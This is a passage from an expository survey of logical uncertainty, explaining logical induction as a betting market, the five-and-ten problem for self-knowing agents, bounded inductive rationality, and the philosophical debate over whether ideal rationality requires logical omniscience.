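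A program can get around the theorem by changing its credences over time. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trivial example, which starts with credence 0 in every claim, lists all proofs, and raises its credence in a claim to 1 when a proof of it appears. Its credence in every theorem therefore eventually reaches 1. The contrarian can't exploit this program, because it never marks a credence as final. But the program is useless to someone who has to bet on a conjecture before a proof appears, because until then it gives both the conjecture and its negation a credence of 0.

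In 1964 Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a true generalization about numbers should approach certainty in it. Garrabrant and colleagues report that no computable process can converge to coherent credences that meet this requirement.

### Credences as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed logical induction as a method for assigning probabilities to claims before they are proved. The method keeps the betting test from the Dutch book argument but limits who may bet and how the bets are valued.

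Each day, the reasoner announces its credence in every claim of a formal language as a price between $0 and $1. A share in a claim is worth $1 if the claim is true and nothing if false, and the reasoner has to buy or sell shares at the announced price.

A separate program, the deductive process, publishes a growing list of theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner can use this list, but it is meant to give theorems high prices well before they appear there.

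The list also determines how to value shares whose claims remain open. A world is an assignment of "true" or "false" to every claim. It is plausible on a given day if it makes everything on that day's list true and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". A world in which a hard theorem is false may therefore remain plausible for a long time. For any finite set of claims, a program can work out which combinations of truth values are plausible today. This addresses a weakness in the Dutch book argument, in which a person's prices were judged against a set of possible states that she could not work out.

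The traders are programs that look for mispriced claims. On day n, a trader's computing time is limited to a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps. In that time it must output a strategy, which specifies how many shares of each claim to buy or sell depending on the day's prices. For instance, a trader might compare a claim with its double negation, buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. More exactly, the values of everything the trader has bought and sold up to day n, taken over all days n and all worlds plausible on day n, must be bounded below but not above.

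Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at $0.50 forever, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process publishes the claim on day 10. The trader's largest loss in any plausible world is $4.50, on day 9. From day 10, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader is $5 ahead that day and gains another $0.50 each day after that, forever.

Traders can also profit from claims that the axioms never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the axioms prove "A or B" without proving either A or B. A trader who buys ten shares of A at $0.20 and ten of B at $0.30 spends $5. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of A and B is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10.

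A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no trader with polynomial computing time can exploit it, that is, win without limit while risking only a fixed amount. A computable market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor. The criterion is weaker than de Finetti's, because a bookmaker who knows one long proof can still win some money from a logical inductor.

### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

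Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by constructing one. The central idea is to look at the traders' strategies before announcing any prices, then choose prices at which the traders as a group can gain almost nothing.

Suppose two traders trade shares in a single claim at price p. The first orders 10 × (0.6 − p) shares, so it buys below $0.60 and sells above it. The second orders 5 × (0.3 − p) shares. Their combined order is 7.5 − 15p, which is zero when p is $0.50. At that price the first trader buys one share and the second sells one. One trader gains $0.50 and the other loses $0.50 whether or not the claim is true, so the market maker loses nothing.

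If the claim turns out to be true, the second trader has less money left to bet. Suppose this halves its orders on the next claim of the same kind. The combined order becomes 6.75 − 12.5p, and the price rises to $0.54. Over time, traders whose strategies work have more influence on prices than the others.

The full algorithm has three parts. The first gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could take the trader's total losses past that budget in some plausible world.

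The second part combines the traders into a single firm. No program can determine which other programs always finish in polynomial time, so the algorithm pairs every program with every possible time limit and stops it when the time runs out. New traders join every day. The k-th trader with a budget of b dollars has a weight of 1/2^(k+b) in the firm. The weights shrink fast enough that the firm's total possible loss, over all traders and budgets, is at most $2.

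The third part sets the prices. For each claim, it looks for a price that does not change under the following rule:

new price = old price + number of shares the firm orders at the old price

If the result is above 1, the rule replaces it with 1, and if it is below 0, with 0. A price stays the same under this rule in three cases: the firm orders nothing, buys at $1, or sells at $0. The firm cannot make a profit in any of them. If the firm's orders change continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices that stay the same for all the claims at once.

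This is why the traders' orders must change continuously with price. Consider a claim that amounts to "my price today is below $0.50". If the price is below $0.50, the claim is true and traders want to buy it. Otherwise it is false and they want to sell. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at $0.50 would trade at every price, but a trader whose orders change continuously must order nothing at some price. *Bounded Oracle Induction* develops the same algorithm from a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The paper notes that these oracles rest on a generalization of Brouwer's theorem.

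The exact prices may have infinitely many decimal places, so the algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2^n dollars on day n in any world. Over all days, the firm gains less than $1.

It follows that no efficient trader can exploit the market. If one could, it would still gain without limit when restricted to a large enough budget. The firm holds a fixed fraction of that trader's position, and its other positions lose at most $2 in total, so the firm would also gain without limit, which is impossible because it gains less than $1.

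### Following a digit of π

Consider a long list of claims of the form "the digit of π in position k is a 7". The positions grow so quickly that nobody can compute a digit by the day its claim comes up. Let D be the thousandth claim on this list.

Early on, the price of D can be anything, such as $0.50. At that price, a trader that sells a share in each claim on the list collects $0.50 per share and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of $0.40 per share. If the price is $0.02, buying brings an average profit of $0.08 per share. These traders have to wait for the digits to be computed, and they cannot place too many new bets before the old ones pay out. But they eventually make enough money to push the prices of claims on the list towards $0.10, where neither strategy is profitable.

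If the market has learned this pattern by day 1,000, the price of D is about $0.10. The prices of the ten claims about that digit, one for each possible value, add up to about $1. Hacking's rule would have let a person put nearly all her credence on one digit for no reason. A logical inductor may do this occasionally, but it cannot keep doing it forever for such digits, because a simple trader would exploit it.

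Much later, the deductive process computes the digit. If it is a 7, a share in D is now certain to pay $1. A trader that buys one share a day at $0.10 would make $0.90 each time, so the price has to approach $1. If the digit is anything else, traders sell and the price approaches $0.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of the n-th claim on such a list approaches the right frequency, here 0.1, as n grows. The proof assumes that the digits of π are pseudorandom for these traders, meaning that no efficient strategy can pick out a part of the list where 7s are more or less common. If someone found a quick test that was usually right about whether a digit is odd, the market's prices would eventually have to reflect its results.

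### What logical inductors learn

For each result below, P_n(A) is the price of claim A on day n.

The price of every claim converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could exploit the market. If a price fell below $0.40 and rose above $0.60 infinitely often, a trader could buy one share each time it was low and sell it each time it was high, making at least $0.20 per cycle while never holding more than one share.

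The limits are coherent. The probability of every theorem approaches 1, the probability of every refutable claim approaches 0, and the limits together satisfy the original axioms of probability, although no program could compute them. *Market Logic I* attributes this coherence partly to the rules of the market, which assume classical logic. An earlier draft of the theory let a trader exchange one share of a claim and one share of its negation for $1. If the prices were $0.50 and $0.45, a trader could buy both for $0.95 and exchange them for a profit of five cents. The result therefore gives someone who doubts classical logic no independent argument for it.

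The probabilities of claims that the axioms leave undecided end up strictly between 0 and 1. If the price of such a claim fell towards zero, a trader with $1 could buy one share for at most $0.50, another for at most $0.25, another for at most $0.125, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1, but there would always be a plausible world in which all its shares paid out. The theorem does not determine where between 0 and 1 the price settles.

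The market can learn a pattern in a series of theorems long before the deductive process proves them. Let A_1, A_2, A_3 and so on be theorems that a program can write down quickly, however hard they are to prove. Then P_n(A_n) approaches 1. For example, suppose a slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the axioms do not prove this in general. The claim "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write down, and running the program proves it for each n. If the market has learned the pattern by day 1,000, it gives the claim for input 1,000 a high price that day, even though the deductive process might need a million days to finish the run.

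Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who produced many results without proofs. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he could reasonably trust a new one before checking it. Similarly, if a quick source of claims always turns out to be right, the market comes to assign high probability to its new claims before they are proved.

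The market's prices also come to reflect logical relations between claims whose truth the market can't predict. If exactly one of "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" is true for each input, the three claims' prices on the relevant day eventually add up to about $1. A bounded reasoner's credences can thus respect known relations between claims long before she knows which claim is true.

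According to the calibration results, if the market repeatedly gives claims on a list a price near $0.80, and the share of true claims among them converges, then about 80% of them are true. If the share does not converge, even good credences can look badly calibrated. For example, suppose one distant digit of π decides the truth of the first claim on a list, another decides the next ten, another the next hundred, and so on. If nobody can predict the digits, $0.50 is the right price for each claim. But after a billion true claims in a row, a reasoner who gave each of them a probability of 0.5 appears badly calibrated.

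### Trusting a later self

A logical inductor can also assign prices to claims about its own prices, and it learns to predict them. Its current credence in a claim approaches the average credence it expects to have later:

P_n(A_n) ≈ the value that the market expects on day n for P_f(n)(A_n)

Here f(n) is some later day, and the difference between the two sides shrinks to zero as n grows. If the market's expected credence in a claim next year is about 0.9, its current credence is already about 0.9.

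Another theorem concerns the market's current credence in a claim, conditional on its own future credence. Roughly, even if the current credence is low, it rises to at least about 0.95 on the condition that the later credence will be above 0.95. The later credence carries this weight because it will be based on more proofs and more time.

Claims that refer to the market's own prices can be exceptions. In one sequence, the nth claim amounts to "my price on day n is below $0.80". The nth claim's price on day n approaches $0.80 as n grows, and stays so close to it that no efficient trader can predict which side it will fall on. The theorem about trust therefore uses conditions that change gradually near the threshold. For a paradoxical claim like these, the market's current prices can imply that an exact future price would be wrong.

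The results also cover confidence in the axioms' consistency. If the axioms are consistent, the market's price for the claim that a search for a contradiction will fail approaches 1, for searches of any length that a program can specify. But the price of the general claim that the axioms are consistent converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1, because the axioms neither prove nor disprove it. Philosophers who think that accepting a theory commits a person to its consistency would want greater confidence in the general claim.

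Self-trust can give a bounded reasoner good grounds to defer to what she would believe after more thought, even if she cannot predict it in detail. However, the theorem covers only a later stage of the same process, not an adviser with new concepts or different standards of argument.

### What the theorems leave out

All these guarantees concern what eventually happens, so a person who has to bet tomorrow gets no guarantee about tomorrow's price. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a market will still be a logical inductor if someone changes its prices on any finite number of days, as long as the later prices stay the same. For example, someone could replace every price on day 23 with zero.

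She also cannot calculate how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every claim, a day by which the price would be close to 1 if the claim were a theorem. She could look for a proof while checking whether the price was still below that level after that day. Since the price of a claim that is not a theorem has a limit below 1, she would eventually find either a proof or a price that was too low. She could then determine whether any claim was a theorem, which Church and Turing's result rules out.

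The prices on a particular day may also be incoherent. In an example from the paper, the market prices "A and B" at 0.12 on day 17 but B at only 0.01, because its prices do not yet reflect how "and" applies to the two claims. The usual formula divides the first price by the second, which would give A a probability of 1,200% if B is true, so the definition has to cap the answer at 100%.

The algorithm is far too slow to use because it searches for prices by brute force while simulating more and more traders. Its designers call it impractical. In their shorter 2017 paper, Garrabrant and colleagues add that how it updates its probabilities is not very transparent. Good had wanted to know how a chess player should change her estimate after analysing a few more moves. The theorems establish that a good method exists, but they do not provide a rule she could follow during a game.

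A logical inductor also does not select which questions to work on. Savage wanted a theory his bettor could use to decide when a digit was worth computing. The market uses more computing power every day, whether or not a decision depends on the result.

### The five-and-ten problem

Using these credences to make decisions is also difficult, most of all for a reasoner who knows all the consequences of her own program. To choose well, she has to consider what would happen if she did something else. But if she can work out what she will do, "I do something else" contradicts what she knows. Baker similarly questioned whether an omniscient person can deliberate. A simple program shows how the reasoning can go wrong.

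Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. The agent knows its own program and the program that determines its payoff, which is simply the value of the bill it takes. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the following form, where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10:

"If the agent takes the $5, it gets x, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets y."

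The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and takes the $10 otherwise. Although taking the $10 pays more, the agent always takes the $5 if it has enough time to search.

Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if the agent takes the $10, it gets $0." The argument has four steps:

1. Suppose that S has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
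2. In that case S is true. The agent takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half is correct. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its condition is false. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half is also true.
3. The agent's axioms can prove everything in the first two steps. They therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 says that whenever suitable axioms prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", they also prove S. So S has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

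Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and the agent does not believe anything false. The mistake is to use the logical "if" to predict what would happen. Once the agent is going to take the $5, "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true simply because it won't take the $10. "If it takes the $10, it gets a million dollars" is true for the same reason.

Switching from proofs to probabilities does not by itself solve the problem. If the agent is certain that it will not take the $10, it assigns probability 0 to taking it, and the usual formula for the expected payoff of taking it divides by zero. More thinking does not help, because the agent's choice keeps the spurious statement true.

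The example depends on how this agent uses its proofs. Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by making the $10 the default and the $5 the response to finding a proof. A different program might take the $10, but the designer has to build that in, because knowing more logical consequences does not lead the agent to it. An idealized version of a person, if she knew every consequence of her own psychology, would likewise need a way to assess acts she knew she would not perform.

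### Learning which advice to follow

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) describes agents that face a series of decisions and learn only from the rewards of the options they take. This avoids the question of what reward an untaken option would have brought.

In each round, the agent chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also has access to a set of hypotheses, for example all those that a program can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and attaches a number, called a promise, to the reward that the option will bring. A boundedly rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

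- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- It has grounds for every hypothesis that it keeps rejecting. The agent rejects a hypothesis in a round if the promise is higher than its own estimate. If this happens infinitely often, the agent must also have followed the hypothesis in certain test rounds, and the rewards must have fallen short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

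Neither condition is enough by itself. An agent that always estimated 0 would satisfy the first but reject every hypothesis with a positive promise, including those that keep their promises. Always estimating 1 would avoid rejecting any hypothesis, but the agent would overestimate unless it earned 1.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take either 0.6 or the value of a remote binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. One hypothesis recommends taking the 0.6 and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only a finite number of times. From some point on, the agent's estimates must be at least 0.6, and since it may not overestimate, its average reward must be at least 0.6 too. If it can't predict the digits better than chance, choosing them yields only 0.5 on average, so it must take the 0.6 in nearly every round.

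Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 1. The agent may reject this hypothesis only if it keeps testing it. If it tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it runs 20 tests in the first million rounds. Each test earns about 0.1 less on average than taking the 0.6. The shortfall against the promise grows without limit, by about 0.5 per test, while the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

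If the fixed payment is 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends betting on the digit and promises 0.49 will do better than it promises. The agent must eventually trust this hypothesis, so it learns to bet on the digit. Oesterheld and colleagues note that nobody knows whether guessing remote digits of π better than chance takes roughly as much work as computing them. They do not require the agent to value the bet correctly in the first round.

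The same conditions handle a case where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. An agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a second option, which gives 1 if the agent's program takes the certain 0.5 and 0 otherwise. Suppose the agent is logically omniscient and always chooses the better option. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, the second option is worth 1, so it takes that instead. If it knows that it will take the second option, that option is worth 0, so it takes the 0.5. Neither prediction can be correct. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5 because it finds that it receives 0 whenever it takes the second option and 0.5 whenever it takes the first.

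Testing also prevents a spurious argument from lasting in a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. Suppose the $10 is worth a reward of 1 and the $5 a reward of 0.5. The hypothesis "take the $10 and expect 1" is right whenever the agent tries it. The agent therefore cannot keep rejecting it because of a proof that the $10 would bring nothing, and has to take the $10 in nearly every round.

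Oesterheld and colleagues prove that agents with limited computing power can satisfy the criterion. Two of their three main results concern how much such an agent earns. If one option guarantees at least a certain reward, the agent learns to earn at least that much, so nobody can run a Dutch book against it forever. If one option is a lottery that is random, or looks random to the agent, the agent learns to earn at least the lottery's average payoff.

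The third result is that two such agents playing a game can settle into any pattern of play that gives each of them at least as much as it could secure alone. This includes cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The theorem does not guarantee that the agents will cooperate.

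The agents need many rounds to learn, so this approach offers little help with a choice that comes up only once, such as what goal to give a powerful AI. The agents also consider only the reward for the present decision, so they would ignore that spending their savings today leaves less for tomorrow.

### From beliefs to values

This work shows that a reasoner can be uncertain about logical truths without being free to believe whatever she likes. No program can have fully coherent credences about arithmetic, but a program can approach them, and an exact criterion distinguishes better methods from worse ones. The traveller with 20 towns could reasonably have a credence of 0.7 that the shortest trip is under 900 miles, then raise it to 0.9 after some calculation, without learning anything new about the roads. Since her aim is clear, these are also reasonable credences about what would satisfy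 it.

The same approach applies in principle to Christiano's virtual person. A mathematical definition determines the number he would output after deliberating, and Garrabrant and colleagues define expected values for such quantities as well as credences in claims, so a logical inductor could assign an expected value to his output. But its estimates improve through bets that the deductive process eventually settles. A claim about a distant digit of π has a long list of similar claims, many of which are easy to check. Nobody has ever completed a deliberation like the virtual person's, so there would be no similar settled cases to learn from. The market would have to rely on simpler facts about how people think, and the theorems don't establish how soon it would connect those facts to his output.

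Contradictory values cause a more basic problem, because most of the theorems assume that the axioms are consistent. Suppose someone gives the deductive process the four conflicting beliefs about the populations A, A+ and B. It eventually outputs a contradiction, and from then on there are no plausible worlds in which to value any trader's shares. By the definition of exploitation, no trader can then gain without limit, so every sequence of prices satisfies the criterion. The theory gives no guidance until the person decides which belief to give up.

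In the work of Oesterheld and colleagues, agents receive a number after each choice that measures how well it went. From 2020, other researchers tried to describe values inside logical induction, without an external reward. A person who gives up her belief that B is worse than A but keeps her preference for higher total welfare receives no such number. She may later feel that she chose well, but that feeling comes from the values she has after the choice, and she might have felt the same after giving up a different belief.

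## 2015 to 2026: Does ideal rationality require logical omniscience?

Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, argues that ideal rationality requires fully coherent credences about arithmetic, although no program can have them. On his view, a perfectly rational person would be certain of every logical truth, even if she knew very little about the world.

In 1993 the philosopher Richard Foley had objected to treating logic and facts so differently. He argued that if knowing all of logic is an ideal people can only approach, so is knowing all the facts, yet nobody thinks every gap in a person's factual knowledge makes her less rational.

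Smithies replies by imagining a version of Descartes's demon, who controls how things seem to a person. If the demon makes a woman see a garden that is not there, she will be wrong but still rational. But if he makes contradictions seem true to her and she believes them, he has made her less rational.

The demon example shows at most that rationality excludes gross logical errors. To reach omniscience, Smithies relies on an argument by the philosopher David Christensen. In one example, Kelly knows that she is near a grizzly cub and that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, but she does not put the two together. Cherry also knows that anyone near a cub is in danger, but she does not conclude that Kelly is, because she does not know that Kelly is near one. Only Kelly has reasoned badly. Christensen argued that people who stopped making every mistake of Kelly's kind would, in the limit, be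 logically omniscient, though they would still lack factual knowledge such as where all the bears are.

### Justification without proof

Smithies assumes that rationality requires a person to believe whatever she has sufficient justification to believe. He therefore needs something that justifies certainty in theorems nobody has proved, and he holds that their truth does. On his view, experience justifies beliefs about the world, but a logical truth itself justifies believing it, and no evidence can weaken that justification. Everyone always has this justification, at least for claims whose concepts they have or would have if they were ideally rational.

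People can have a justification without using it. Suppose two students believe the same difficult theorem, one because she proved it and the other because he guessed. According to Smithies, both have conclusive justification for the theorem, but only the first believes it in a justified way. The second would just as readily have believed a false claim that looked similar. Experience, such as working through a proof, enables people to use a justification they already had.

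Smithies expects to extend the account to arithmetic. The traveller with 20 towns would then have conclusive justification for believing that a particular route is the shortest in her table, even before she opens her laptop to calculate it. Levi's commitments likewise exist before anyone works them out.

### A standard nobody meets

No human being can be certain of every logical truth, but Smithies does not think this removes the requirement to be. A patient with Capgras delusion believes that an impostor has replaced his wife, and we call the belief irrational even though he cannot give it up. Smithies sees no reason why an inability shared by everyone should excuse us from a requirement of rationality when one person's inability does not excuse him.

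Smithies still has to explain why we often consider logical uncertainty reasonable. In another of Christensen's examples, someone has proved a fairly complex theorem and checked the proof several times. She would be foolish to bet her house against a nickel that the proof is correct. Smithies agrees that she should refuse the bet by ordinary standards, which take human limitations into account and govern praise and blame, but he holds that she should accept it by ideal standards.

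He derives the ordinary standards from the ideal ones. We rank a person's options by the ideal standard, remove those she cannot take on the basis of good enough reasoning, and recommend the best of the rest. For example, a squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat should ideally shake his opponent's hand. But if he is so angry that he might hit his opponent with his racquet, he should leave the court at once.

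One objection is that if ordinary praise and blame follow the lower standard, the higher one appears to matter only to imaginary people. Smithies replies that the lower standard approximates the higher one. But he does not mean that people should try to get their credences as close as possible to the ideal values. Suppose someone gives you a list of 50 theorems and 50 refutable claims, all so complicated that you can only guess which are which. The ideal credences are 1 for the theorems and 0 for the refutable claims. By ordinary standards, you should have a credence of 0.5 in each.

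A common penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the difference between a credence and the truth value, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. If you give every claim a credence of 0.5, your average penalty is 0.25. If you instead guess, giving 0.9 to the claims you pick and 0.1 to the rest, and are right about half of them, the average rises to (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.41. Even if you guessed them all correctly by luck, Smithies would not call your credences nearly rational. For him, a person approaches the ideal by reasoning in ways that are more sensitive to which claims are true.

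The ideal can then explain why a proof is better than a guess. But a critic can also explain this by saying that proofs are more reliable, without claiming that the person who guessed should have been certain all along.

### Dogramaci on accuracy and interest

The penalty for inaccuracy is also the basis of a popular argument for coherence, which the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. Suppose that L is a logical truth and a person has credence 0.9 in L and 0.1 in not-L. Since L is true in every logically possible world, her total penalty is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 in all of them. With credences of 1 and 0, it would be zero. Joyce proved that for any credences that violate the axioms of probability, there are coherent credences that are more accurate in every logically possible world.

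Dogramaci accepts the theorem but denies that it shows anything about rationality. Someone who was certain of Fermat's Last Theorem without a proof would have had a perfectly accurate but irrational belief.

He also distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". In one sense, an ideal theory of belief is a simplified one that leaves out the limits of memory and time. The simplification makes the theory easier to work with, but that convenience is no reason to accept an absurd result of it. In the other sense, which Smithies has in mind, an ideally rational person follows every norm of rationality perfectly. Dogramaci sees no reason to think that such a person would have unlimited memory or speed, because he knows of no norm of rationality that requires people to calculate faster. Someone who counted the beans in every jar of jellybeans, quickly and without error, would be an ideal counter, but nobody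 ought to do that.

Kelly's mistake with the bear cub then needs another explanation. Dogramaci bases one on Harman's warning against cluttering the mind. On this account, a person is required to believe a claim if she is, or ought to be, interested in it and it follows from what she knows by a simple step or in a way she recognizes. Otherwise she is at most permitted to believe it. Kelly ought to be interested in whether she is in danger. She has no such interest in most theorems, so removing mistakes like hers would not make a person logically omniscient.

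Christensen had compared perfect rationality to perfect chess, which is also beyond human ability but makes sense as an ideal. Dogramaci answers that a chess player has to make a move on every turn, whereas a person can have no opinion on a claim. He makes a similar reply to Smithies. Even if everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, that justification may only permit belief, and Smithies does not argue that it also requires belief.

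Interest cannot be the whole explanation, because the traveller is very interested in which route is shortest but is not irrational before she has calculated it. Dogramaci's condition that the consequence be simple or recognized exempts her, but only because her reasoning is limited. A reasoner to whom every proof was as obvious as Kelly's inference would have to believe every consequence that she was interested in, or should be interested in. That is much less than omniscience, but it may include everything that an adviser needs to know about a particular choice.

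### The logic drug

Another objection accepts that the reasoner is perfect and asks what she should do when she has evidence that she is not. Philosophers call evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning higher-order evidence. Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, adapts a case from Christensen. Dr. Smart, a brilliant logician, writes down a correct proof of a logical truth, L. She then learns that someone slipped her a drug she could not have noticed, and that it has probably impaired her logical reasoning.

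In Christensen's version, the drug impairs 99% of the people who take it. To put rough numbers on the case, suppose that half of the proofs by impaired logicians are correct, and that half of the flawed proofs happen to reach a true conclusion. Suppose also that unimpaired logicians make no mistakes. An impaired logician's conclusions are then true three-quarters of the time. Someone who knew these figures but could not assess the proof would have the following credence in L:

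0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.75 ≈ 0.75

Skipper and Smithies agree that if Dr. Smart is an ordinary human logician, she should become less confident, at least by ordinary standards. To stay certain, she would have to assume that the warning was misleading, and she has no independent reason to think that she is immune.

Skipper then supposes that Dr. Smart never makes a mistake in logic. She could still have evidence of impairment, because whether her brain works reliably is an empirical question, and a person can know all of logic without knowing the answer. Since her evidence is the same as before, Skipper thinks it would still be dogmatic of her to ignore it. She should lower her credence in L, and so ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience.

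Smithies accepts that a perfect reasoner can have misleading evidence of this kind, but he thinks she should remain certain of L. She can argue that because L is true, she has not arrived at a false belief in L through bad reasoning. A human logician should not use this argument, because he would use it just as confidently after a flawed proof. The perfect reasoner would never make that mistake, since she is never certain of a logical falsehood. If the drug did affect her, she would no longer be a perfect reasoner.

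She can check that her beliefs about logic are all true, but she may still doubt that she reached them by good reasoning. In the drug case, Smithies suggests, she might conclude that she probably made a mistake but still ended up with a true belief.

Skipper objects to this conclusion in particular. Dr. Smart would have to believe that her proof was probably flawed and had led her to the truth by luck. After 20 such proofs, she would have to think that she had been lucky 20 times in a row. Skipper considers this plainly irrational. He acknowledges that some philosophers think a person can rationally consider herself lucky to be rational, for example when her upbringing has influenced her beliefs. He also grants that one might perhaps say something similar about Dr. Smart.

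A defender of Smithies could say that Dr. Smart should not attribute her 20 successes to luck. Suppose all 20 proofs come from one session under the drug. With the numbers above, the chance that an impaired logician would reach 20 true conclusions is 0.75^20, or about 0.003. Dr. Smart is certain that all 20 are true, so her credence that she was immune should rise from 0.01 to about 0.76. Skipper would presumably reply that she is using the beliefs in question as evidence of their own reliability. The underlying disagreement is about whether a reasoner may rely on her certainty of L when she assesses evidence about how she became certain of it.

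His other objection concerns the human logician. Smithies holds that the logician has conclusive justification for L even after the warning, but that the warning prevents him from using it. In other cases, people who fail to use their justification could do so by reasoning better. For example, a baseball fan with strong evidence that his team will win may believe it out of wishful thinking, but he could base the belief on the evidence instead. The logician has already reasoned correctly, and his evidence prevents him from using his justification. Skipper doubts that anyone can have a justification that they cannot use even in principle, although he allows that there may be exceptions.

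### Ideals in conflict

Christensen draws a different lesson from the case. He thinks that rationality includes at least three ideals:

- A person's beliefs should respect logic.
- Her beliefs about the world, including beliefs about her own reliability, should fit her evidence.
- Her confidence in a conclusion should reflect how reliable she thinks her reasoning was.

Dr. Smart cannot satisfy all three. If she stays certain of L, she ignores the possibility of a mistake, and if she does not, she fails to respect logic. Christensen thinks that all three can still be real ideals, since people have to balance other values against each other too.

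Skipper finds it hard to believe that rationality could make demands that are logically impossible to meet together. He also thinks that, of the three demands in this case, the one about logic clearly ought to give way. If Christensen agrees, Skipper sees little difference between Christensen's position and the view that ideal rationality does not require logical omniscience. But a demand that gives way can still make a difference. Someone who breaks a promise to a friend in order to take an injured stranger to hospital has done the right thing, but still owes the friend an explanation.

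Skipper thinks that even reasoners with no evidence about their own reliability should not be certain that they are infallible, and that this doubt should carry over to logic. If he is right, restricting the omniscience requirement to these reasoners does not save it. He also suggests, without developing the idea, that logic may constrain only how people reason, not which beliefs they end up with.

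An idealized adviser could face the same problem if someone told her the process that created her was faulty. She would keep all her logical conclusions if she followed Smithies, but qualify them if she followed Skipper. Two advisers with unlimited powers and the same information could therefore give different advice.

### Learning one row at a time

A theory for limited reasoners also has to specify how their credences should change as they learn logic. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, develops Hacking's proposal for this purpose. Dutch book and accuracy arguments both compare a person's options across a set of possible worlds. Pettigrew argues that the relevant worlds are those he calls personally possible, meaning those that the person has not yet ruled out by observation, reasoning or any other mental activity.

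If a person has not ruled out a world in which L is false, selling a bet on L for $0.90 does not lose her money in every world she still considers possible, and her credence of 0.9 in L can be rational. She must still obey the axioms of probability across her own set of worlds. As she reasons, she removes worlds from the set and scales up her credences in the others until they add to 1 again.

One of Pettigrew's examples is a student who meets Peirce's law, "if (if (if p, then q), then p), then p". It is a logical truth, but few people see this at a glance. She draws up its truth table, which has four rows. Suppose that she starts with credence 0.5 that the formula is true in every row, and gives 0.125 to each of the four ways in which it might fail in exactly one row. Her credence that it is a logical truth then rises as she fills in the table:

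| Rows checked | Credence still in play | Credence that the formula is a logical truth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |

Pettigrew also tries to say when a person deserves criticism for her ignorance of logic. He uses Good's 1967 theorem that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. The theorem helps with Savage's question about the cost of thinking. The earlier bet costs 50 cents and pays $10 if a certain digit of π is a 7. A person with credence 0.1 expects to gain 50 cents by buying it without calculating. If she could find out the digit first, she would buy the bet only if it was a 7, for an expected gain of 0.1 × $9.50 = $0.95. The calculation is therefore worth up to 45 cents to her. If it costs $20, she should skip it, and nobody should blame her for not knowing the digit.

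Pettigrew keeps logical omniscience as a requirement for reasoners with no limits, because they can calculate without giving anything up and so have no excuse for remaining ignorant. The theorem alone does not fully justify this requirement, because a calculation that could not affect any decision has no value by its standard. To require such reasoners to work out every logical truth, one must also count accurate beliefs as a benefit in themselves.

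The updating rule can't restore a person's credence in a world she has ruled out, because that credence is 0 and scaling up never changes a 0. If the student makes a mistake in her table and rules out the true possibility, she can't recover it by following the rule. She also can't use the rule to become less certain of Peirce's law when she learns that someone has drugged her.

In a 2026 blog post, *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz rejects the approach of adding impossible worlds. His example is a weak chess player who makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two moves. The player knew how every piece moves, and nothing in an explanation of the checkmate would be new to him. Schwarz asks which impossible situation the player is supposed to have considered possible. It can't be one in which the opponent's bishop was unable to move, because the player knew that it could. In Schwarz's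 view, the player had all the information but failed to put it into a form he could use.

Pettigrew deliberately takes no position on what his worlds are. He requires only that each world make every claim the person considers either true or false, so he could treat "this move is safe" as a single claim without describing how it could be true. That makes the model consistent but does not explain why the player missed the checkmate. Schwarz does not think existing theories of divided minds explain it either, since people can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. He would like a model of how people store and retrieve information but is unsure whether a simple one exists.

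### Why study ideal believers?

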